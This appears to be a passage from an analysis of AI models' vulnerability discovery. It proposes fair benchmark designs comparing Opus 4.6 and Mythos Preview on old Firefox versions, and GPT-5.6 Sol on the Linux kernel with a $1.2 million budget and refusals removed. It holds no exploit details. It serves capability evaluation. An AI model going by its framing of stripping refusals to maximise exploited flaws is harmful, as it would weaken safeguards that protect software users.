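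### Rerunning the older model

Running Opus 4.6 again in Mozilla's current pipeline would be the most direct way to find out how much of the increase in new flaws found in Firefox came from Mythos Preview. The result would depend on which version of Firefox Opus 4.6 searched.

Many of the flaws Opus 4.6 could find in Firefox have since been fixed. If it still found 100 new vulnerabilities in today's version, that would show that the February search found far fewer than the model could have found with a better harness and more runs. If it found only five, we couldn't tell whether the model was weak or whether developers had already used Mythos Preview and other tools to find and fix the flaws it could find.

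A fairer test would restore Firefox to its state before the February fixes and give both models the same harness and budget. Joe Cooper did something similar with nine bugs for the blog *I've done some things*. The Firefox test should count everything the models find, not only how many of the 271 bugs Opus 4.6 rediscovers.

Mythos Preview would also need to search the old version, because the 271 flaws it found were in a later one. Each model would need several runs, without internet access because the fixes are now public.

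For Linux, the equivalent test would run GPT-5.6 Sol on the October version of the kernel with the October pipeline and a budget of $1.2 million. Sol would also need to be as free of refusals as the cybersecurity model. If Sol exploited about 390 flaws, the newer model would have exploited about 2.4 times as many under equal conditions. If Sol exploited 800, most of the increase since July would have come from the budget, the pipeline and the removal of refusals.
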